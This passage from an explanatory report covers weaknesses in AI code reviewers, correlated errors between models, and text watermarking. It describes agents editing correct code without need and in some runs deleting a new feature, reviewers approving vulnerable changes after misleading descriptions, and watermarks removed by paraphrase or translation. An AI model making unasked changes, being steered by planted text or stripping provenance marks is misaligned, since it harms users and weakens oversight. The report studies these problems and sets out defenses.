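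Newer models still find fault with correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents review and fix five changes that needed no fixing, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. The request to fix the code may have encouraged these changes, but when the agents also had a separate rule-checking program that found nothing wrong, they left the code alone every time.

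### Authors, consequences and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues varied other kinds of context given with 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and their harmless counterparts. In one test, they stressed either the delays caused by false alarms or the damage caused by a missed vulnerability. In another, they told the model that an automated analysis had already marked the code as safe or as vulnerable. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, three models flagged code after the alarming version of each context than after the reassuring one.

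| Model | Consequences: vulnerable code | Consequences: harmless code | Earlier verdict: vulnerable code | Earlier verdict: harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21.5 | +21.7 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 | +18.7 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 | +20.6 | +4.3 | +5.3 |

In every row, the flag rates for vulnerable and harmless code rose or fell together. This suggests that context changes how readily a model flags code more than how well it tells vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT 5.2 reacted to the earlier verdict in the opposite direction, flagging more code when it read that an analysis had found the code safe.

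Information about the author also had uneven effects. Llama 3.3's detection rate was 46 percentage points higher when the code was attributed to a first-time contributor with a rejected submission than when it was attributed to a long-time contributor. Sonnet 4.6's overall rate was nearly the same for a junior developer and a senior security engineer, but it caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the security engineer.

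Researchers wrote all of these framings, as they did in many of the medical tests of format. Alexopoulos and colleagues also put their framings in the request to the model, and a model may trust a request more than a developer's description. The experiments test how reviewers respond to wording that researchers chose, not how they are affected by the descriptions that assistants write in everyday work. Measuring that effect would require reviewing the same changes with and without real AI-written descriptions.

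### False assurances from analysis tools

Many projects also use static analysis, in which software examines code without running it and reports possible problems. A description may give the result in a line such as "All security checks passed". In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models use the reports themselves, across 16,572 reviews of C and C++ functions by eleven model configurations.

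They wrote an analyzer that produces short notes about each risky operation in a function, then made false versions of the notes. Some were false assurances, which described a check that the code lacked. One cited line 12 as the place where a function checked a value, but line 12 only returned an error code. Others were false alarms, which reported a check as missing when the code contained it. The model could catch either kind of error by reading the function.

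DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when the accompanying notes were true, but 64% when the notes contained false assurances about the same operations. In a later replication, four of the seven models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms in the notes did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of fixed functions, compared with 67% when the notes were true.

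Liu and Gao suggest that a model told that a check is missing looks for it, finds it and judges the function safe, while a model told that the check is present may stop looking. In its explanations, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which fits this account.

Across the seven models in the replication, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. This result limits the conclusion that context only changes how willing a model is to flag code. If it did only that, false alarms should have raised the share of "vulnerable" verdicts about as much as false assurances raised the share of "safe" ones. A specific claim that a model can check may therefore work differently from a general remark about security.

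The failure arose partly because the model did not check the notes as well as it could. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate request to check each note against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. When they gave the model the results of this check before its review, detection rose from 54% to 66% on 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances. Alibaba's qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

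Rewording the notes inside the review request was less reliable. Presenting each assurance as something "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a second set. The smaller increase could again be due to chance. A project that tested such a wording only once could easily overestimate how much it helps.

True notes barely improved accuracy, so checking notes helps mainly by avoiding harm from false ones. The check doubles the number of requests to the model.

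### Comments that had little effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about comments, the notes programmers write inside code. Thornton prepared 100 short, vulnerable programs and gave each several sets of comments without changing how the program worked. Some comments falsely claimed that a security team had reviewed the code and cited a ticket number as proof.

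Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reviewed the programs. Without any comments, the commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the open models detected 53% to 72%. The false comments changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. More elaborate false comments worked no better than simple ones.

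Thornton tested only 100 programs per model and could have missed a real effect of a few percentage points. Every program was vulnerable, so the results, like the first column of the framing table, don't show how often reviewers flag harmless code.

The difficulty of the task may also explain why Thornton's findings differ from the others. He wrote each program around one known flaw and confirmed that ordinary analysis tools could detect it. Shahriar and colleagues found that context had a larger effect on vulnerabilities that require reasoning about what a program does than on those with a recognizable pattern. A model that recognizes a textbook flaw has less reason to rely on a comment. In a long file from a real project, the flaw may be less obvious and the comment more influential.

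### Reviewing without the description

Alexopoulos and colleagues also used misleading text to get Claude Code and CodeRabbit to approve changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, and succeeded in 32 of 33 cases. When they repeated those 32 reviews without the description, the tools detected the vulnerability in 16 cases. Claude Code detected it in 12 of 17 cases and CodeRabbit in 4 of 15.

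When the researchers removed the commit messages and code comments along with the description, the tools approved only four changes, all of which they had also approved with a neutral description. The researchers traced three of these approvals to a bug in CodeRabbit. Removing all the accompanying text therefore eliminated the effect of the misleading wording, which could still appear in commit messages and comments when only the description was removed.

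Every change in that experiment was vulnerable, so it doesn't show how removal would affect reviews of ordinary changes. Thornton tested a similar defense, deleting comments, and found that weaker models detected fewer vulnerabilities because they lost helpful context. Giving the models a static analysis tool's findings to check worked better, and they detected 96.9% of vulnerabilities. Those findings were warnings rather than assurances, and Liu and Gao found that models tend to check warnings.

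Without a description, a reviewer also doesn't know the purpose of the change. If a developer wants a five-second timeout and the code sets five minutes, the code may run without errors, and only the description reveals the mistake. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that about 55% of 80,000 pull requests stated their purpose and a similar share explained the code. These pull requests dated from 2019 or earlier, before modern AI assistants.

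Pirouzkhah and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 60% considered descriptions very or extremely important. The developers use them to understand a change and, later, to find out why someone made it. An automated reviewer could ignore the description during a security check, but the project would still need to keep it for developers.

A false description can even help a reviewer. In one of Alexopoulos and colleagues' tests, a change was described as adding protection against a network attack, and the reviewer warned that the code removed that protection. A reviewer that never saw the description couldn't have noticed the contradiction.

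One way to keep this benefit is to review in two steps. The AI first examines the code without the description and records any security problems. It then reads the description to check whether the code does what the developer wanted, but a reassuring sentence in the description isn't enough to cancel an earlier warning. The studies above support the separate parts of this approach, but none tested them together.

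Meta's system, ARCTIC, already separates code from intent in a similar way. One model summarizes what the code does without seeing the description. Another compares this summary with the developer's intent, which the system infers from sources such as the description and her conversation with the assistant. It looks for instructions that the assistant ignored and for risky changes that nobody requested. Maddila and colleagues tested the system on 118 changes, and its ratings of how well the code matched its purpose agreed closely with people's (0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, a change can match its purpose and still be unsafe.

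On the login page, such a comparison could show that the developer had asked for speed and the assistant had removed a check. A reviewer that uses the same model as the assistant might also treat the check as redundant, but it could still report the removal and ask where else the program checks what users type. The developer would have to find the answer in the code, because the assistant's description contains only the claim that the check was unnecessary.

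## Whether a second model catches the first model's errors

One remedy in the login page case is to use an AI reviewer from a different company than the assistant's. Clinics often have this arrangement already, because patients choose their own chatbots and the clinic chooses its software. The hope is that models with different training will have different weaknesses, so the second can serve as an independent check on the first. The check is weak if the models have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make errors on the same items.

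### The joint miss rate

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a text. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that accept the same false claim:

**joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))**

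m1 and m2 are the shares of errors that the first and second reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated, positive when they tend to fall on the same errors, and negative when each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. The square root reflects how much the reviewers' results vary from one error to the next, and it converts ρ into a share of errors. When both miss rates are 30%, the square root equals 0.21, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of errors that both reviewers miss from 9% to 19.5%.

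| Correlation (ρ) | Errors both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

The last column matters most when a person carries text between two systems, because the first model has already made its error and the outcome depends on whether the second model catches it. With a correlation of 0.5, a second model that catches 70% of errors in general would catch only 35% of the errors that reach it.

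### How closely models' errors are related

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards, which are public rankings based on a fixed set of questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

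These percentages measure something different from ρ, which describes how often two models fail on the same questions. If both models fail but give different answers, a person comparing the answers can see the disagreement and look into it, whereas matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A clinic therefore can't tell from the names on two products how independent they are.

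Random guessing may be too low a baseline for agreement between models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would often choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement depend on how researchers define independence and on which models and questions they include. The baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but an error that both models accept reaches the patient whether the cause is shared training or a tempting mistake.

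Newer measurements also find substantial correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which Kohli calculates makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

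A legal test gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without giving them sources. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

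Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mixed set of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within companies' model families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they used simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from their internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

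The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and replacing one reviewer with one that misses 20% reduces that share to 12.6%.

### A different reviewer or a better one

Three experiments from 2026 tested reviewers on actual documents and code. In the first, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. One of the two models then read each draft and submitted a final version, without being able to run the code. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked.

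| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final versions that passed | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The final pass rate depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. Programs that Claude reviewed ended near 90%, and those that Codex reviewed ended near 84%. Claude also programmed better, so its success with Codex's drafts could come from greater ability. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether it does.

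Claude and Codex each repaired three of the ten failed programs that Claude had written, so Codex was no better than Claude at fixing Claude's mistakes. Ten programs are far too few to settle whether a second model does better. Some repairs were also trivial. In at least one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the program.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 Korean-language texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, and so did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%).

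This result may reflect GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than the benefit of using a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors on the pieces where both reviews worked, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and this difference could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song concludes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of the reviewer's ability.

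We can also use Song's counts to calculate a correlation (ρ) of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The correlation is a rough figure because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Claude's results also varied between runs, from 29 to 56 errors.

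The third experiment tested reviewers on mistakes that had already passed one check. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that various AI agents had proposed to repair the web software Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a review of the labels identified 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could write and run their own tests.

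Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Opus, the strongest model, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. All the reviewing models came from one company, so the experiment shows the effects of effort and model size but not of using another company's model.

The acceptance rates may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Still, these patches resemble the errors that reach a receiving system in practice, because the obvious errors had already been removed.

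A proper comparison would use reviewers that are equally good on their own and differ only in how closely their errors match the writer's. Chen made a similar comparison for combining answers and found that, at matched quality, a group of models with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model. Having different errors seems to help when ability is equal, but none of these three review experiments tested that case.

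### Models that review their own work

A patient might also carry text between two products that run the same model. The second product may still catch errors, because a model can recognize mistakes that it makes when writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), Blain and Noiseux asked five models to look for security problems in 89 programs that the same models had written. A mathematical solver had proved that each program contained a vulnerability. The models recognized 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o recognized 12 of its 18.

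However, every program was vulnerable, so the figure shows that models can flag their own vulnerable code, but not that they can tell it from their secure code. The models are also now old.

Moving text into a new conversation could by itself help a model catch errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, cites an experiment with 14 open models that failed to correct errors in their own answers 64.5% of the time on average, but corrected the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. A person who pastes a chatbot's text into another system removes the signs that a model wrote it, so even the same model might examine it more critically.

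Song's later data provide little support for this. Claude's reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, compared with 27.1% in the session where it had written the text. The difference could be due to chance, and the new session also did not include the original request.

### When a review makes a correct draft worse

Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, about one in eight. In one case it replaced a working method for calculating medians with a new one that failed the tests. In the examples they read, Xiang and colleagues noticed that helpful reviews tended to fix one small flaw, while harmful ones discarded a sound design and started over. They did not count how often each happened.

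Models also change their own correct answers to wrong ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 setups on a test of yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers on this test but overturned 159 right ones. Newer models can do this too. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tested judgments about simulation results, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices on review and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15.

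A review can introduce more errors into a better draft because there is more correct material to damage. Suppose a reviewer repairs 60% of wrong items and damages 5% of right ones. If 70 of 100 items are right, it repairs 18 and damages 3.5 on average. If it rewrites the patient's page from the first section, which has 38 true claims and 2 false ones, it repairs 1.2 claims and damages 1.9 on average, leaving 2.7 errors instead of 2. This reviewer reduces errors only in text that is less than about 92% correct.

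Some false alarms occur because the reviewing model doesn't know that something exists. Song used keywords to sort the mistaken objections that GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models raised, and found 136 that dismissed features or tools linked to Claude as nonexistent. A clinic's model could likewise mistake a newly approved drug for one that a chatbot made up, and remove it from a patient's medication list.

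A safer design lets the second model flag a passage but not rewrite it. The original then stays in place, and a person can reject a bad objection. The system also has to record whether the review took place. In the first run of the experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a usage limit cut off the reviews of 29% of the problems, and the software counted the empty replies as approval. The researchers noticed and repeated the reviews, but a busy clinic might not notice the same failure.

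### What can settle the question when two models agree

Reliable information from outside the models can prevent most of this damage. In one part of *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, researchers told models whether their first answer was right before asking them to revise it, and the models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. Telling a model that its answer was wrong helped less consistently, because the model may still be unable to produce the correct one.

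For code, this outside information can be a specification, which states what the program must do. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in five short programs that follow specialized rules and had four AI reviewers examine each program five times. One program broke a medical coding rule that certain codes for external causes of injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed the error every time, but an automated check of the program against a specification caught it.

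Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped values as correct in all five reviews, and Gemini caught the error in all five. So a different model can supply knowledge that the first one lacks, but someone who sees only that the two disagree would have to check the aviation rule to know which is right. Zietsman chose the errors before writing the specifications, so his results don't show how many unexpected errors a normal specification would catch.

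A test checks a program's behavior directly, but only for the inputs it tries, which is how Shen and colleagues' wrong patches passed. The solver in *Broken by Default* goes further by searching for an input that triggers a particular kind of fault, but it can find only the kinds its makers described. Tests that an assistant writes for its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. If the assistant treats the login check as redundant, it is unlikely to write a test that fails when the check is gone.

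In law, the equivalent is a database of cases and statutes. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* relied on several AI programs to check his brief, but looking up each case would have exposed the fakes. The lookup also has to include reading the source. Manrique and colleagues had an AI judge classify 5,140 citations in the models' answers about Colombian law. It rated 45.2% as real provisions that didn't support the claim and only 1.6% as nonexistent. Checking only whether each provision existed would have caught about one in 30 of the bad citations.

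Errors in medical facts about one person are the hardest for a second model to catch, because it can't use general knowledge to detect an error like the penicillin allergy. The formula's ρ comes from general tests, so it can't predict failures that occur because both models lack the same information.

Gorbett and colleagues propose detecting some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three sets of claims, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but this method could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer. Two models that read the penicillin line would accept that the woman is allergic and reject that she isn't, so the method would miss the error.

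To check such a line, the clinic needs a source that doesn't come from the chatbot's page. The scanned printout, a visit note that repeats it and a summary of that note all come from the same sentence, so they aren't independent, though they may look like three records. For the tacrolimus error, a pharmacy record showing that the doctor canceled the prescription would be independent evidence, because it comes from her decision and not from the scribe's note.

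## Watermarks and attached origin records: what survives copying

If the clinic could see that the scanned printout, the visit note and the summary all came from a chatbot's page, they would no longer look like three independent records. AI companies are trying to make this possible with *provenance marks*, which are labels, attached records or statistical signals that show where a text came from. People who carry AI output copy it, shorten it, reword it, print it and repeat it aloud, so a mark helps the clinic only if it survives these steps.

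### A label on the page

The simplest mark is a visible line such as "Written with ChatGPT". A doctor can read it without any software, and it remains when a patient prints the page. But it is lost if the patient copies only the answer, or deletes the line to avoid explaining it. Companies also let users leave such labels off. Google now does this with the visible watermark on content made in Gemini, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off visible watermarks for AI-made content in Gemini*. A model that reads a labeled page may also ignore the label, as Bing and Bard did with Griffin's disclaimer.

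### A signed record in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a file's history to the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains the steps. The program that makes the file records statements about it, called assertions, such as which software produced it. It packs these into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key, so that other programs can verify who issued it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone changes them.

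According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches origin records, called manifests, to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check them with a free tool. OpenAI warns that people can lose this kind of record by uploading or downloading a file, changing its format or taking a screenshot. When a patient copies an answer out of a chat window, there is no file to carry a record.

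Version 2.4 of the standard therefore has three methods for text. The software package described in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. Web pages hold the manifest in their HTML, while program code and similar files hold it in a visible comment block. For other plain text, the software writes the manifest in invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between two versions of the character before them, such as a plain and a colored symbol.

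Copying the text also copies the invisible characters, so the record can pass through an email or a portal message. But Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text* notes that the standard recommends this method only when no other is feasible. A document published by the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for characters, objects that the scheme breaks the rules for variation selectors. A program that enforces those rules could remove the record.

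Security software could also remove the manifest. If courts filter out hidden text, as the CNJ advises, they might remove an invisible manifest along with any attack. Deleting code comments to protect an AI reviewer would also delete any manifest stored in them.

If a patient copies only three lines and misses the invisible characters, the record is lost. If she includes them, the hash no longer matches, and software can report that the text has changed but not whether she cut a greeting or altered a dose. C2PA also allows companies to keep manifests in an outside repository, but the clinic would then need a way to find the right entry from a pasted paragraph.

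For now, this matters little for ordinary chatbot answers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both state that they add no hidden characters to text. They mark it through word choice instead.

### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a statistical watermark that software adds while the model writes:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for the next position.
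2. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the green tokens.
4. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores.

The lists change at every position, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and calculate how unusual the count is:

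**z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))**

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance, so the top of the fraction is the excess over that number. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance. A z of 4 means the excess is four standard deviations.

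Suppose γ is 0.5 and a marked page has 130 green tokens out of 200. Chance would give 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Suppose the patient then copies only a 40-token paragraph with the same share of green tokens, 26 out of 40. Chance would give 20, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and z is only 1.9. With a threshold of 4, a detector would flag the page but miss the paragraph. At this share of green tokens, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold.

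The high threshold protects people who wrote their own text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* calculates that only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that in practice the test gives more false positives than its formula predicts. One reason is that the formula is an approximation. For the 40-token paragraph, the formula gives a 2.9% probability of at least 26 green tokens by chance, while an exact calculation gives 4.0%.

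The method also needs text in which the model could have chosen other words. A stricter version forbids red tokens, so 16 tokens are enough to detect the watermark, since 16 green tokens out of 16 give a z of exactly 4. But that version would sometimes forbid the only correct word. If green tokens get a bonus instead, the model can still write "penicillin" when "penicillin" is red, and the text has one fewer green token. A medication list is mostly drug names and doses, so it may contain little of the watermark even though it is the part of the page a doctor most needs to trace.

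### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text uses a keyed tournament instead of the green list's bonus. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text and gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which either "overcast" or "grey" could complete.

In a small tournament, the software draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so "overcast" and "grey" will probably each appear several times. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score of 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, it pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, choosing at random if they tie. The model writes the candidate left after three rounds. The scores depend on the preceding words, so "overcast" has no general advantage over "grey".

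When one next word is nearly certain, all eight candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". Code contains less of the watermark for the same reason, although comments allow more choice of words. To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores of its words. The scores average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

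OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, who explained it with a similar example. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" and "cold", half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, both words remain equally likely. With any one key, the model's choice is still partly random, and OpenAI limits how much of that randomness the watermark may use up.

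### Why small edits do so much damage

In these methods, the detector checks each token using the h tokens before it. If someone changes one token, the detector can't correctly check the next h tokens either. If a person replaces a random share r of the tokens, a token keeps its signal only if it and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, which is true of a share (1 − r)^(h+1).

The table applies this to a 400-token text that is 65% green and starts with a z-score of 6. The simplest form of the green-list method uses a window of one token. Desyatirikov (2026) used a window of four for SynthID-Text in *Watermark Claims Under Test*.

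| Tokens replaced | z with a window of 1 | z with a window of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 1.4 |

OpenAI's measurements of textGrain show a similarly steep decline. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. A patient who puts a quarter of a chatbot's page in her own words would therefore usually remove the mark without intending to.

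Detection rates before any editing depend on the text's length and subject. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics. OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, which is far more lenient than a z of 4. If patients gave a clinic 10,000 pages they had written without AI, a detector with this setting would flag about 100 of them.

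### Paraphrase, translation and paper

Rewording a whole text damages a watermark much more than swapping in synonyms. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) paraphrased texts in which a detector had first found a mark. Paraphrasing removed the mark from every text marked by two green-list methods and from 58 of 59 marked by SynthID. The SynthID test used a research toolkit, and this setup found the mark in only 20% of the texts before paraphrasing, so Google's own system may do better. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which detection of SynthID fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

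When a weaker model can already hide a text's watermark by rewording it, using a stronger model makes little difference. *VOW* (2026) tested watermarked texts reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo and by the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the watermarks could be reliably detected afterwards, and the paper's own method found fewer than 10% of the reworded texts. OpenAI described this weakness in August 2024, before it had released any text watermark. Its detector struggled with translation and with rewriting by another model, and the company called it "trivial" to bypass, according to The Decoder (2024).

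The table combines these results with what follows from the way each mark works.

| What the courier does | Visible label | C2PA record | Statistical watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file | Survives | Survives unless the upload strips it | Survives |
| Copies the whole text | Survives if copied too | Lost with the file; the invisible-character version can survive | Survives; textGrain found in 80% of texts at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 |
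| Copies an excerpt | Usually lost | Lost, or the hash no longer matches | Weaker; z falls from 4.2 to 1.9 in the example |
| Swaps synonyms | Survives | Hash no longer matches | textGrain detection falls from 92% to 66% or 17% |
| Paraphrases | Usually lost | Lost, or the hash no longer matches | Lost in 58 of 59 SynthID texts |
| Translates | Survives if translated too | Lost, or the hash no longer matches | SynthID found in 23% of texts |
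| Prints and scans | Survives | Lost | Should survive, apart from misread words |
| Says it aloud | Lost unless mentioned | Lost | Lost unless read out word for word |

The entry for printing and scanning is a prediction rather than a measurement. Printing preserves the words, so the watermark should survive when software reads the text from a scan. A misread token weakens the watermark as much as a changed one. If the software misread 1% of the tokens and the detector used a window of four tokens, about 95% of the signal would remain.

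A translation can also add a watermark. If a woman writes her medical history in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the English text carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. But an English letter she wrote in her own words would carry no watermark, even if it repeated a chatbot's false statement.

When the clinic's AI condenses the patient's page into a few lines, it chooses new words, which will almost certainly remove the chatbot's watermark. If the clinic's model also watermarks its text, the summary will carry that model's watermark whether the allergy information came from a laboratory, a nurse or a chatbot. The clinic would therefore have to check the patient's page for a watermark before its AI summarizes it, and store the result with each claim taken from the page.

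### Which chatbots mark their text and who can check

Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, with a transition period until December 2 for older systems. The three best-known chatbots now have text watermarks or have announced them, but their coverage differs.

| Chatbot | Where its text carries a watermark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
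| Claude | Worldwide, in all 19 models that Anthropic lists | Eligible organizations, in a private preview |
| ChatGPT | In the EU, for eligible users, as the rollout reaches them | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| Gemini | In Google's consumer products | No public detector for text |

In six older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anthropic has opened its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic's examples don't include hospitals or law firms.

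OpenAI said in October that it would add watermarks to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that use its models through the API, its interface for other software, can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. On November 6, Timewell (2026), a guide from a Japanese company, could not confirm that marked text had reached individual ChatGPT users.

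For Gemini, Google DeepMind says it marks images, audio, text and video across its consumer products (quoted in Lead Stories, 2026). That statement doesn't cover text that other companies' software gets from Gemini. Google opened its detection website to everyone on October 7, but the site is for checking photos, video and audio (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

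If the penicillin patient lives in the United States and uses ChatGPT, her page has no watermark. If she uses Claude, it has one, but her clinic probably can't read it. Even a clinic with access would need a separate check for each company, because one company's key can't detect another's watermark. It would also have to send a patient's medical details to whoever runs the detector. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can usually leave out the watermark.

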